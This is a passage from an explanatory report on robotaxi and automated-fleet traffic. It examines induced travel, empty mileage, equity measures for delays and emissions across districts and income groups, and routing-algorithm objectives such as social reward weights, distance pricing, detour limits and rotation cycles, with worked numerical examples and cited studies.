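These estimates count different things, so they can't simply be averaged. The figure for older people and the young covers travellers whom Taiebat and colleagues leave out, and the Atlanta figure covers empty cars, so in principle one could add all three. The chauffeur pilot already includes some of each kind of travel. The ranges also depend heavily on how far the cost of time is assumed to fall. Taiebat and colleagues cite a survey in which a car equipped as an office lowered that cost by 26%, while 60% is the usual upper limit. On a ten-minute trip, or for someone who gets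 carsick while reading, the saving may be close to nothing.

### What happened with ride-hailing

Only one of these estimates allows for the fall in distance that many people hoped shared fleets would bring. People once had the same hope for Uber and Lyft. In a 2014 study, MIT researchers argued that ride-hailing could reduce car ownership and ease traffic. According to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026), two of them later withdrew that conclusion because ride-hailing had increased traffic and emissions, partly through fares low enough to encourage trips that people wouldn't otherwise have made. They expected robotaxis to have the same effect.

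The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025 Final Report* (2025) attributes about half of the increase in congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing, in a passage quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox*. The authority thinks it reasonable to expect that robotaxis are similarly adding to traffic as they spread. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* puts ride-hailing's share of the increase in traffic at two-thirds, but the authority's own figure is safer to use. Both figures are shares of the increase, not of all traffic.

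A robotaxi adds traffic when its passenger would otherwise have taken a bus. 48 Hills (2024), a San Francisco news site, cites a study in which more than half of ride-hailing trips either replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles. Only 5.8% were trips people wouldn't otherwise have made, and public transport was the mode riders most often gave up. So most of the added traffic came from people changing how they travelled.

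Those shares make a large difference to estimates of how much driving robotaxis add. From April to June 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 6.7 miles per ride, 3.9 of them with a passenger. If every passenger would otherwise have driven the same route, each ride added 2.8 miles. If half of them would otherwise have used no car, each ride added about 4.8. The 4.8 figure is a little too high if some of that half would have carpooled, but it is the better guess if Waymo's riders resemble Uber's.

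The effect on public transport is less settled. A University of Kentucky study of 22 American cities found that after Uber and Lyft arrive, rail ridership falls by 1.29% a year and bus ridership by 1.7%, according to Streetsblog SF's *Study: Uber and Lyft Caused U.S. Transit Decline* (2019). But *Uber vs Trains* notes that published estimates range from a rise of about 5% within two years of Uber's arrival to a fall of 16% after four years. Ride-hailing may well bring passengers to a suburban railway station while drawing them away from a downtown bus route, and an average over whole cities would hide both effects.

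### What robotaxi riders did before

Waymo says its service will turn out differently. According to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Means Way Mo Cars According to Uber Docs* (2026), Anthony Perez, a policy manager at the company, has said that it won't draw people from public transport, but will carry them to and from stations and discourage car ownership. Perez also says that Waymo makes the whole ride-hailing sector grow. That fits what Streetsblog NYC, which ran the same article, found in Uber's documents. Waymo didn't replace Uber trips in the cities where it arrived, and people there used Uber more.

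A growing sector doesn't prove that traffic has increased, since the new rides could all have replaced trips in private cars. It does rule out the simplest reason to expect no extra traffic, which is that robotaxis only take over rides Uber drivers used to provide. Uber, which is planning its own robotaxi service in San Francisco, also has a commercial interest in saying that the market is expanding.

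Ride receipts illustrate why it is hard to measure how many trips easier travel creates. YipitData, a market-data firm, used receipts to compare Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix in the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, including 268 who had started using Waymo in between. Those 268 were already taking 72% more Uber trips than the others before they tried Waymo, so they don't represent the average resident well. Receipts also don't record whether a ride replaced a bus trip, walk or drive.

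Few people use driverless cars so far, too. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which more than nine in ten American adults had never been in one. In a Los Angeles survey by USC Schaeffer, a research centre at the University of Southern California, 5% of residents had used a robotaxi in the past year and 28% had used an ordinary ride-hailing service. If such a small group changed total traffic or car ownership, the effect would be very hard to detect in citywide statistics.

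A city can get the missing information cheaply by having the operator ask a random sample of riders, at the end of the trip, how they would have travelled without the service. The answers would be imperfect, but they would replace a guess about the most important number in the calculation.

### The case for shared fleets

Shared fleets could plausibly cut driving. Someone who owns a car has already paid for it, so another kilometre adds only fuel and time. A robotaxi passenger pays for the car, the depot and the company's profit in every fare, and may think harder about each trip. With the elasticity of −0.6, a person who gave up a car would travel 30% less at a fare of about 0.85 per km, even if not having to drive halved the money value of travel time.

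But that 30% refers only to passenger travel. Waymo's cars drove 41% of their distance empty in the spring of 2026, and at that rate the vehicles would cover 19% more distance than the private cars they replaced. Total distance would fall only if former owners cut their travel by more than 41%, or if strangers shared rides, which they seldom do. Cheaper fares would increase the distance further. At a fare of 0.40 per km, the generalised cost would return to the original 0.55, and people would travel as much as they did when they owned cars.

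Car ownership can also fall while driving increases. In Sacramento, the chauffeured car served several members of a household in turn, and the mileage of the household's other cars fell by 53%. One participant imagined keeping one car instead of two. Owning fewer cars would free up parking space in a city, but the households drove 60% more in total.

The forecasters therefore disagree mostly about whether people will own automated cars or pay by the trip, and about how much of the driving will be empty. Forecasts of less traffic depend on high fares per kilometre, shared rides and short empty trips, all together. Private ownership leads to more traffic almost automatically, because each extra kilometre is cheap and the car can drive home empty. A charge per kilometre would make extra driving more expensive, but owners could still choose to pay it and send the car home empty.

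An assessor can include induced travel in a simulation without settling the argument about it. After the fleet has learned its routes, the assessor raises the number of trips according to the new travel times and an assumed elasticity, runs the traffic again, and repeats until trips and travel times stop changing. The assessor does this once with the cost of time unchanged, then with it cut by a quarter and by a half, to separate the extra traffic caused by routing from the extra traffic caused by not having to drive.

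## Finding which places and groups carry the burden

If human drivers lose an average of 15 seconds a trip, every driver might lose 15 seconds, or one in twenty might lose five minutes and the rest nothing. An assessor has to break the average down by group and place to find out which. Most of the evidence on such breakdowns comes from simulations and travel-demand models. Information about robotaxis waiting on residential streets comes from news reports.

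### Splitting the results

An assessor can split the simulator's record of each car in four ways:

- **Trip length.** Group trips by how long they would take on an empty road, then divide the actual time by that figure. The result is the slowdown. Report minutes as well, because a two-minute wait adds 40% to a five-minute trip and only 7% to a half-hour one.
- **Origin and destination.** Split by each separately. In the morning most trips start at home, so a gap between origins falls on residents, while a gap between destinations falls on people who work in the same place.
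- **Income.** Simulated drivers usually have no income, so the assessor has to borrow the average for the area where the trip starts. That hides poor households in rich districts, and a household travel survey is better where one exists.
- **Street.** Multiply the change in traffic on each street by the number of people who live there.

As with the fleet and human drivers, the analysis should compare each group's travel times with that group's earlier ones. Among fifty districts, one will always come out worst, even if only by chance, so a district deserves attention only if it does badly in most of the repeated runs.

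### When two measures disagree

The simplest measure of inequality is the gap between group averages. The "equity gap" in the river-crossing study is the standard deviation of all travel times, which does not compare groups. The Gini coefficient is the average difference in travel time between two randomly chosen trips, divided by twice the mean travel time. It is 0 when all trips take equally long and approaches 1 when a few trips account for nearly all the travel time.

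Suppose equal numbers of people travel from two districts, East and West:

| Pattern | Trips from East (min) | Trips from West (min) | Average (min) | Gap between districts (min) | Standard deviation (min) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half 10, half 20 | half 10, half 20 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | all 14 | all 16 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | half 20, half 30 | half 20, half 30 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0.10 |

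Pattern 1 has no gap between districts and pattern 2 does, but pattern 2 is fairer by the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation. Pattern 3 adds ten minutes to every trip in pattern 1, which lowers the Gini coefficient even though everybody is worse off.

The gap between groups in minutes is the most useful measure of who bears the burden, and the easiest to explain to a council. The Gini coefficient and the standard deviation are still worth calculating because they can reveal an uneven pattern that a comparison of the chosen groups misses. On the river crossing, moving from the user equilibrium to the system optimum raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.11. Whether that is unfair to a particular district depends on who uses route B. If those people all live in one district, its trips are 6.7 minutes longer than everyone else's, but if the operator picks them at random each day, the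 gap between districts nearly disappears.

### Unequal delays within one fleet

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, applied splits like these to six existing fleet-routing methods. They simulated the streets of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, with trips drawn from each city's taxi records. Every simulated car belongs to the fleet, so the audit compares passengers with one another and leaves out human drivers.

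Two of the six methods are versions of selfish shortest-path routing, and one calculates a user equilibrium. PIBT decides which car moves first when several compete for the same space, and FAIR-RD does the same but gives priority to cars that are running late. The most recent, GLC, guides each car along a shortest path and settles conflicts locally.

The table compares basic selfish routing with GLC with as many cars as junctions (4,594 in Manhattan, 18,702 in Chicago and 10,147 in San Francisco). The last three columns give the standard deviation of the group averages, in units of slowdown. For origins and destinations, Hu and colleagues first removed the effect of trip length.

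| City and method | Mean slowdown | Spread between trip lengths | Spread between origins | Spread between destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, selfish | 4.08 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.44 |
| Manhattan, GLC | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Chicago, selfish | 34.36 | 7.08 | 10.32 | 2.83 |
| Chicago, GLC | 17.31 | 5.67 | 4.54 | 2.42 |
| San Francisco, selfish | 8.23 | 2.03 | 3.09 | 1.55 |
| San Francisco, GLC | 4.60 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.84 |

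Under GLC in Manhattan, a trip that would take 10 minutes on an empty road takes about 35. It typically takes about ten minutes more or less than expected for its length depending on the district where it starts, and about five minutes more or less depending on where it ends. Coordination shortened the average trip in all three cities and narrowed every gap except the one between destinations in Manhattan.

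The trip lengths most affected vary by city and routing method. In Manhattan, PIBT and GLC slowed longer trips more than the shortest ones. In Chicago and San Francisco, the same methods penalised short trips most, while selfish routing mostly penalised long ones. Long routes pass through more places where a queue can form, but any given wait is a larger share of a short trip. The street layout and the routing software determine which effect is stronger, so a city can't assume that the trip lengths worst affected elsewhere will also be worst affected on its own streets.

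FAIR-RD was intended to be fair, but it had the highest mean slowdown of the six methods in Manhattan, at 4.56, and the spread in its slowdown between trip lengths was four times GLC's. Under FAIR-RD, passengers from the worst-served region had 3.4 times the slowdown of those from the best-served one, compared with 2.4 times under GLC.

Hu and colleagues also used the Theil index, which splits inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. Their figures for GLC in Manhattan imply that differences between regions of origin account for only about 9% of the inequality between trips. The rest arises among passengers who start in the same region. Comparing only regions would therefore miss most of the inequality, even though the gap between the best and worst regions is large.

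The sizes of these effects are not forecasts, because all the cars set off at the same moment as a deliberate stress test. The resulting jams were extreme, and even under GLC, Chicago trips took 17 times as long as on an empty road. The simultaneous start probably also partly explains why origins matter more than destinations, since cars leaving a busy district queue there before they can spread out. The differences between places grew with the number of cars in all three cities, so they should be much smaller for a fleet of today's size. Hu and colleagues identified badly served districts but had no data on passengers' incomes or backgrounds, so they could not establish whether poorer people live there. They also proposed a rerouting rule that narrows most of the gaps.

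### Which streets take the traffic

People who never travel with the fleet may still have its cars passing their homes. On the river crossing, the shift from equilibrium to optimum moves 158 cars from route A to route B. If 100 people live along every kilometre of both roads, the number of cars passing each resident's home, added up over all residents, rises by 21%. If 300 people live along each kilometre of A and only 50 along each kilometre of B, the total falls by 9%. The traffic is identical in both cases, so judging a routing scheme on this point requires a map of where people live.

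The most detailed evidence on how routing software redistributes traffic concerns human drivers who follow navigation apps. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and counted the road segments that at least one car used. When up to a quarter or a half of drivers followed an app, depending on the city and the service, the number of segments used rose very slightly. When everyone followed one, it fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 10 to 14% in Rome and 4 to 7% in Milan. Emissions also moved to main roads, with the share of CO2 emitted on highways and main arteries rising from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

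The Gini coefficient of emissions across road segments rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 between half and full adoption, which put an extra 2 to 4% of all emissions on the dirtiest fifth of segments. This increase is hard to compare with the doubling of the main roads' share in Florence, because the two results cover different ranges of adoption and the Gini coefficient doesn't show which roads the emissions are on. Emissions can move from one set of streets to another without changing the coefficient. In the simulations, nitrogen oxides, particles and noise varied from street to street almost exactly as CO2 did, so the roads that gained CO2 also gained local pollution.

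Cornacchia and colleagues argue that this may widen social gaps, because the neighbourhoods beside highways, often on the edge of a city, get more noise and dirtier air. That is plausible, but they didn't match the roads with data on the people who live near them.

Side streets lose traffic in the simulations, but navigation apps have overloaded them in some real cases. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, an earlier version of the study by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, describes Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from jammed highways through its narrow streets until residents couldn't get out of their driveways. In October 2024, drivers following Google Maps around a highway queue in the Italian mountains jammed the local villages. The simulations couldn't have produced either case because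 their routes assumed typical traffic, not a jam on the day. The burden probably falls mostly on main roads on ordinary days and shifts to side streets when a main road is jammed. To find out which side streets are exposed, a city should also simulate a day when a main road is blocked.

Neither case involved an automated fleet, and Waymo's monthly totals in California don't show which streets its cars use. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company suspended interstate driving nationwide after California's freeway ban, so its traffic on smaller roads has probably grown since then.

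Residents can more easily document parked robotaxis. In June 2026, people in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport, complained that Waymo cars were waiting between trips on their blocks at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). Chuck Hudson, who has lived there for 16 years, estimated that the cars came to the front of his house six to twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning, with their headlights shining in and reversing alarms sounding. Travellers looking for free airport parking already took up much of the kerb. Another resident didn't mind the cars and said they usually didn't stay long.

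Waymo replied that parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and keeps cars close to riders. Traci Park, the local councilmember, said that the practice broke city law and that the company had agreed to stop it in Westchester. These accounts come from a few residents of one neighbourhood, so they don't show how common the problem is.

A fleet can burden some places more than others even when its total mileage falls. Letting cars wait at the kerb avoids much empty driving, which benefits the whole city, but people on the chosen blocks put up with the noise and lose parking. Hudson's complaints got the cars off one block, but nearby streets still had them. If an operator moves its cars only in response to complaints, the cars may end up outside the homes of people who have less time to complain or don't know whom to call. A city could check for this by comparing where the cars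 wait with income data for each block.

### Who can pay and who sits in the traffic

Passengers who can read in a traffic jam lose less than the drivers around them, and a bus in the same jam delays everyone aboard. In *The Potential Distributional Impacts of Automated Vehicle Technologies*, Martin and Fairweather (2019) studied the period when only some people can afford automated cars. They used commuting data for the 52 largest American cities and assumed that automated cars would spread among income groups as adaptive cruise control did. In their model, all the extra congestion comes from commuters who give up public transport.

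Under these assumptions, poorer drivers lose most where roads are already full, many well-paid commuters take public transport, and many low-paid commuters drive. Lower-income commuters could lose most in Washington, San Francisco and Chicago, especially if they live far from public transport. In New York, few low-income commuters drive into the city, so the delay would fall mainly on middle- and upper-middle-income drivers. In Austin, the likely buyers already drive to work, and congestion would hardly change at first.

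The paper does not estimate losses in minutes or dollars. It leaves out extra trips by people who already drive, which would make matters worse. It also leaves out any gain in road capacity, which Martin and Fairweather expect mostly after human-driven cars are gone. Its adoption pattern is based on a feature of cars that people buy, and a robotaxi service that charges by the trip may attract riders with a different mix of incomes.

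A larger study of Washington, *Where Are Self-Driving Cars Taking Us?* (Ezike, Martin and colleagues, 2019), ran the region's official travel-demand model for 2040 with all cars automated and counted the jobs people could reach within 45 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, produced it with the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers. If strangers shared rides, the number of jobs reachable by car more than doubled. If most cars still carried only one person, congestion wiped out 80% of that gain, leaving an increase of about 20%.

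They then looked separately at neighbourhoods where low-income and minority residents are concentrated, which hold a quarter of the region's households. In every scenario with automated cars, these neighbourhoods had 6 to 12 times as much driving in congested conditions as the regional average forecast for 2040 without such cars. The neighbourhoods' exposure was about 50% higher than the whole region's.

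Shared automated cars and better public transport had different effects on the gap in job access between two Maryland suburbs at a similar distance from the centre. Landover has a median household income of $54,500 and Bethesda $124,400. With shared automated cars, the number of jobs within reach by car rose by 78% in Landover and 109% in Bethesda compared with 2017, which widened the gap. Better public transport raised the number reachable by transit almost fivefold in Landover and slightly more than doubled it in Bethesda. Part of the difference by car arises because the model kept job locations fixed, and jobs are growing mostly on the richer western side of the region.

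The gains by car also depend on the assumption that companies would sell rides at a reasonable price, which is why the model gave every household access to at least one car. A quarter of households in the poorer areas had no car, so this assumption removes the biggest obstacle they face. Ezike and colleagues cite forecasts of 20 to 50 cents a mile. At those prices, a worker who commutes eight miles each way on 250 days a year would pay $800 to $2,000. At $2 a mile, which they give as the typical minimum for taxis and ride-hailing, the same commute would cost $8,000, nearly as much as the $8,849 a year that an average car cost at the time. An assessor should redo this calculation with the fares an operator actually charges before accepting any claim about access to jobs.

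Who gained also depended on fares and service rules in *Who benefits from AVs?* (Nahmias-Biran, Oke and Kumar, 2021), a simulation of three invented cities modelled on Baltimore, Boston and Singapore. It assumed that robotaxi fares were half those of taxis, with a cheaper shared option. In the Baltimore-like city, most income groups travelled about 16% more, but the two poorest groups increased their travel least. In another version, the operator offered direct rides only for short local trips, and shared rides to railway stations carried a 20% subsidy. The richest group then had the smallest increase, between a third and a half of everyone else's.

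The effects also differed by place. In the Boston-like city, people in the centre could reach less than before because the new cars caused congestion there, while people on the outskirts could reach more. In the Singapore-like city, residents of various districts lost access, and the subsidised rides to stations made this worse by adding cars. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues still judge cities of that kind to have the fairest results, because most people there keep using public transport. They found no clear link between income and location in any of the cities, so we can't tell from their maps whether the districts that lost access are poor.

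Measuring access in dollars can distort comparisons between rich and poor. Suppose a new service saves two people six minutes each, and one values an hour at $40 while the other values it at $10. In dollars, the first person gains $4 and the second gains $1 from the same time saved. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (2023) avoids dollars for this reason and instead estimates each income group's satisfaction. These estimates also lack a natural common unit, so it is safer to report minutes saved and fares paid separately for each income group.

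Planners can reverse a gap in job access between income groups by changing what they ask the software to optimise. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) compares two ways of rebuilding a transit network around shared automated vehicles. When the design ignored fairness, the lowest-income group could reach 2% fewer jobs within 45 minutes than households earning $150,000 or more. When the design gave weight to fairness, the lowest-income group could reach 5% more, but the richest group could reach fewer jobs than under the other design.

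### People who can't drive

Martin and Fairweather point out that automated cars could most help children, older people and people with disabilities, as well as the relatives who now spend much of their day driving them around. In the Sacramento chauffeur experiment, for example, the commute of a household member who couldn't drive fell by half. In the Baltimore-like simulation, older people accounted for 8% of the new travel when robotaxis took them from door to door. A robotaxi service to railway stations was less useful to older people, but children accounted for 34% of the new travel it generated.

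Such gains depend on the vehicle as well as the fare. Ezike and colleagues noted in 2019 that no major manufacturer sold a mass-market car that a wheelchair user could board without costly modifications. An operator that claims to serve disabled people should therefore report how many of its cars can carry wheelchairs, and how long wheelchair users wait compared with other riders.

Comparing travel times misses the benefits to people who used to stay at home, because they have no earlier trip to compare with. An assessor should therefore count the trips each group makes, by age and disability as well as income, and measure how long those trips take.

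## Changing what the routing algorithm minimises

An operator can prevent some of this harm by changing what its software minimises. The software can account for the delay each car causes, penalise distance, forbid long detours, rotate passengers between fast and slow roads, or aim for more equal trips. Each change fixes one problem but may worsen another. Almost all the evidence comes from calculation and simulation, though surveys and a field trial in Amsterdam show how drivers respond when asked to take a slower road.

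### Making cars count the delay they cause

In their simulations of Ingolstadt and Provins, Psarou and colleagues gave each fleet car a reward, a number that the car learns to make as high as possible:

r = −(own travel time) − β × (time imposed on others)

The second term is the marginal cost, which the software measures by simulating the day with and without the car. The weight β sets how much a minute of other people's time counts relative to a minute of the car's own. At β = 0 the routing is selfish, and at β = 1 it counts everyone's time equally.

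Removing the car from a simulation captures effects that a simple formula would miss. Psarou and colleagues' earlier experiment had two routes, one of which has to give way at a junction. In it, one car lost 9.6 seconds because of another that had set off later.

On the river crossing, with 650 habitual drivers on A and 350 on B, one more car delays the others by a total of 16.9 minutes on A or 5.7 minutes on B. The car's own trip would take 4.4 minutes longer on B, so it chooses B only if β is above about 0.4.

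The table shows how average travel times in Ingolstadt changed when 40% of vehicles were automated, compared with before the fleet arrived. A minus sign means trips took less time. The last row follows from the differences Psarou and colleagues report between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2.

| β | Human drivers | Fleet | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |
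| 0.2 | +1.0% | −2.5% | −0.4% |

With β = 0.1, human drivers lose about a third less time, an improvement several times larger than the variation between the three runs. The fleet's gain of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than that variation, so it's safer to say that the social reward did not slow the fleet. The absolute effects are small. On a four-minute trip, roughly the average in the URB benchmark's version of Ingolstadt, human drivers get back about 1.5 seconds, and their trips still take longer than before the fleet arrived.

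At β = 0.2, human drivers gained hardly anything more, the fleet lost a third of its saving, and the overall average was slightly worse than with selfish routing. At 0.5, the fleet's result and the overall average were both worse still. The same pattern appeared in Provins at higher weights, where β = 0.1 helped both groups, 0.5 helped human drivers at the fleet's expense, and 1 made the overall average worse. An operator therefore has to test several values of β on its own streets and can't copy one from another city.

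A calculation for the river crossing shows why a small social weight can help the fleet itself. Suppose 300 automated cars replace 195 drivers on A and 105 on B, the remaining human drivers stay on their usual roads, and each automated car takes the route with the better reward. Before the change, the average trip took 15.0 minutes.

| β | Fleet cars on A | Fleet average (min) | Human average (min) | Everyone (min) |
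|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 260 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.3 | 211 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| 0.5 | 181 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 142 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 14.8 |

When all 300 cars take A, much of the delay they cause falls on one another, so the fleet gains when some of them take another route. A selfish operator that planned all 300 routes together would send about 206 cars over A and get the same fleet average of 15.0 minutes without any social term. In Ingolstadt each car learned separately, so part of the benefit there may come from coordination that a central operator would have achieved anyway. For such an operator, giving any weight to other people's time would probably make the fleet's own trips slower.

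On the river crossing, the overall average keeps improving as β rises to 1, as the theory predicts, but it got worse at β = 0.2 in Ingolstadt and at β = 1 in Provins. Noise is a likely reason, because the second term adds up small changes in hundreds of trips. When β is large, random changes in those trips can obscure the car's own travel time, which is the easiest part for it to learn from.

The earlier study also included a test in Saint-Arnoult, with ten automated cars among 111 vehicles. With the social reward, six of the ten were faster than under selfish routing and four were slower. One car's seven-second improvement accounts for nearly all of the group's gain, and the travel times of the 101 human drivers hardly changed.

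### Computing the cost for only some cars

Calculating the reward takes a lot of computing because every car needs its own extra simulation for every day of training, which comes to 4.14 million runs for 414 cars over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues tried to save computing time by applying the marginal cost only to the cars whose route choices most affected the total travel time of all vehicles. They identified these cars by simulating 800,000 days with varied route choices. The other cars stayed selfish.

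The table compares the versions at β = 0.1. The number of runs includes the 800,000 used for the ranking.

| Cars with the social reward | Extra runs (millions) | Human drivers | Cars with the reward | Other fleet cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.66% | – | −3.74% |
| All | 4.14 | +1.06% | −3.79% | – |
| Top 50% | 2.87 | +1.17% | −3.51% | −4.05% |
| Top 40% | 2.46 | +1.25% | −3.30% | −4.10% |
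| Top 10% | 1.22 | +1.50% | +0.18% | −4.21% |
| Random 10% | 0.42 | +1.60% | −3.45% | −3.78% |

Rewarding the top 40% cuts the number of runs by about 40% and keeps about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers. This trade-off is modestly worthwhile, and more so if the operator can reuse one ranking for several experiments.

The socially routed cars did worse than the selfish ones in every version. The most influential 10% became slightly slower than the drivers they had replaced, while the other fleet cars saved more than 4%. When the 10% were chosen at random, they lost much less time, so choosing the most influential cars concentrates the loss. Each simulated car makes the same trip every day, so the same passengers would probably lose time repeatedly.

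### Putting a price on distance

A routing algorithm rewarded only for saving time will choose a long detour to avoid a short delay. Psarou and colleagues report only travel times, so their results can't show whether the socially routed cars drove farther. On the river crossing, the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time has 21% more vehicle kilometres than the user equilibrium.

The operator can correct this by adding a third term, a fixed number of minutes for every kilometre driven. The table shows the routing pattern that minimises the sum of the three terms across all 1,000 drivers, again assuming that route A is 4 km long and route B is 12 km.

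| Cost of a kilometre (min) | Cars on A | VKT | Average time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 597 | 7,220 | 14.82 |
| 0.5 | 629 | 6,970 | 14.88 |
| 1 | 660 | 6,720 | 15.07 |
| 2 | 723 | 6,210 | 15.83 |

A penalty of half a minute per kilometre saves 250 km and lengthens the average trip by 0.06 minutes, or about four seconds. The added time is small because, near the time optimum, moving a car from B to A hardly changes total travel time but always saves 8 km. Later increases lengthen trips more, and raising the penalty from one minute per kilometre to two saves another 500 km but adds about 46 seconds to the average trip.

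With the half-minute penalty, the trip on B is also only 5.3 minutes longer than the trip on A, instead of 6.7, and fewer cars pass the homes along B. But trips on A take about 46 seconds longer than at the time optimum.

How many minutes the algorithm should count for each kilometre depends on what the city wants to minimise. For the petrol car in the emissions calculation, driving a kilometre produces as much CO2 as about 1.35 minutes on the road, and using that figure puts 682 cars on A, which minimises CO2. If time is worth $9 an hour and running a car costs $0.25 per km, a kilometre costs as much as 1.7 minutes, and the total cost is lowest with about 702 cars on A.

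That last price reverses an earlier verdict. The 100 selfish cars now lower the total cost of travel because they raise traffic on A from 650 to 685, closer to 702, even though the remaining human drivers lose 25 seconds each. This assumes that B is three times as long as A, but it shows why an assessor should settle the price of distance before comparing routing methods. The price should also cover kilometres driven without a passenger, because otherwise the software could shorten occupied trips by driving farther while empty.

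### Limits on detours

A price on distance still allows a very long detour if it saves other people enough time. Some researchers therefore minimise total travel time while keeping every trip within a limit. They call the resulting traffic pattern a constrained system optimum. According to the review *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021), the usual method is to list, for each origin and destination, only the routes that are at most a fixed percentage longer or slower than the best one.

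A limit based on length is easy to check because it doesn't depend on traffic, but it can backfire. On the river crossing, a rule that no route may be more than 50% longer than the shortest would close B to everyone. All 1,000 cars would take A, and each trip would last 25 minutes.

Limits based on the times people actually experience avoid this. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, compare three ways to measure how unfair a pattern is to people making the same trip:

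- The slowest route in use divided by the fastest.
- The slowest route in use divided by the travel time at the user equilibrium.
- The average trip divided by the fastest route in use.

At the system optimum on the river crossing, these ratios are 1.55, 1.15 and 1.22. Su and colleagues' theorem implies that on other networks where delay grows with the square of traffic, as it does here, each ratio can get arbitrarily close to 3 in the worst case.

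The table shows the lowest average travel time on the river crossing under each kind of limit.

| Rule | Cars on A | Time on A (min) | Time on B (min) | Average (min) | VKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 597 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 7,220 |
| Slowest route at most 10% above the equilibrium time | 640 | 13.2 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 6,880 |
| Slowest route at most 25% above the fastest | 672 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 6,630 |
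| Average trip at most 25% above the fastest | 597 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 7,220 |

Su and colleagues prove that a limit on the average ratio allows a lower total travel time than the same percentage limit on the worst ratio. They argue that a worst-case limit is brittle because a single extreme trip can determine the result. But in this example the average limit changes nothing, and the 403 drivers on B still take 55% longer than those on A. A city that wants to promise something to each passenger needs the worst-case limit, which here adds about 21 seconds to the average trip and saves about 600 km of driving.

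Limits on experienced times are harder to compute because each car's route changes those times. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) describes the exact problem as generally intractable. An operator will therefore probably use an approximation, and should report how often real trips went over the limit.

### Taking turns on the slow road

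Rotation shares the slow trips among drivers instead of limiting them. In *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) give the example of three drivers who each need five minutes when they choose their own routes. If they coordinate, two of them need three minutes and the third needs six, so the average falls to four. Over three days, each driver takes the slow route once and the fast one twice. Traffic is at the system optimum every day, and each driver averages four minutes over the three days.

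Such a cycle always exists. The operator puts the drivers in a queue, assigns routes by place in the queue, and moves everyone one place each day. After as many days as there are drivers, each driver has taken each route as many times as every other driver has. The cycle is shorter if the numbers of cars on the routes have a common factor.

On the river crossing, 597 drivers would use A and 403 would use B each day. These numbers have no common factor, so a full rotation would take 1,000 days. Rounding to 600 and 400 shortens it to five days and adds only half a minute to the 1,000 drivers' combined travel time. Each commuter would then take A on three days of the working week and B on two. A trip takes 12.2 minutes on A and 18.8 on B, compared with 16.4 at the user equilibrium, so each person saves about eight minutes a week.

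The operator can rotate drivers between the routes in any pattern, including one based on a price on distance. With 625 cars on A and 375 on B, the rotation repeats every eight days, and the cars together drive about 220 km less per day than at the time optimum.

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated cycles for 2,078 pairs of origins and destinations in Barcelona. The median cycle lasted 11 days, but 5% took more than 90 days and the longest took 777. They report that the system optimum saves 3% of total travel time, or 670 vehicle-hours a day, but the totals in their table imply 2.3% and about 490 hours.

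The long cycles led them to a simpler rule, which gives the fastest routes each day to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. This doesn't guarantee perfect equality, but it works when traffic changes or people travel irregularly. In Barcelona, it cut their measure of inequality to 16% of its original value after five days and 7% after ten. The measure squares the differences between drivers, so at 7% a typical difference in minutes is still about a quarter of what it was. Results for Anaheim, Berlin, Sioux Falls and eastern Massachusetts were broadly similar.

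Rotation shares a loss evenly among travellers but doesn't remove it. In Barcelona, travellers on 17.5% of the origin and destination pairs had longer average trips at the system optimum than at the user equilibrium, so a full cycle of rotation would still leave them worse off. Hoffmann and colleagues propose ruling out such losses in the calculation but leave the difficult mathematics to later work. Small fleets have the same problem. If 100 social cars share the river crossing with 900 human drivers, the fleet's average trip rises from 15.0 to 18.0 minutes, and rotation only spreads the extra three minutes evenly.

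A commuter's trip would also vary by more than six minutes from day to day. Announcing the schedule in advance could make this less of a nuisance than a random delay, but the slow day may still fall on the morning of a job interview. Hoffmann and colleagues mention schemes that let people save up credit for urgent trips, though these may no longer reach the system optimum.

### Guidance that aims for equal trips

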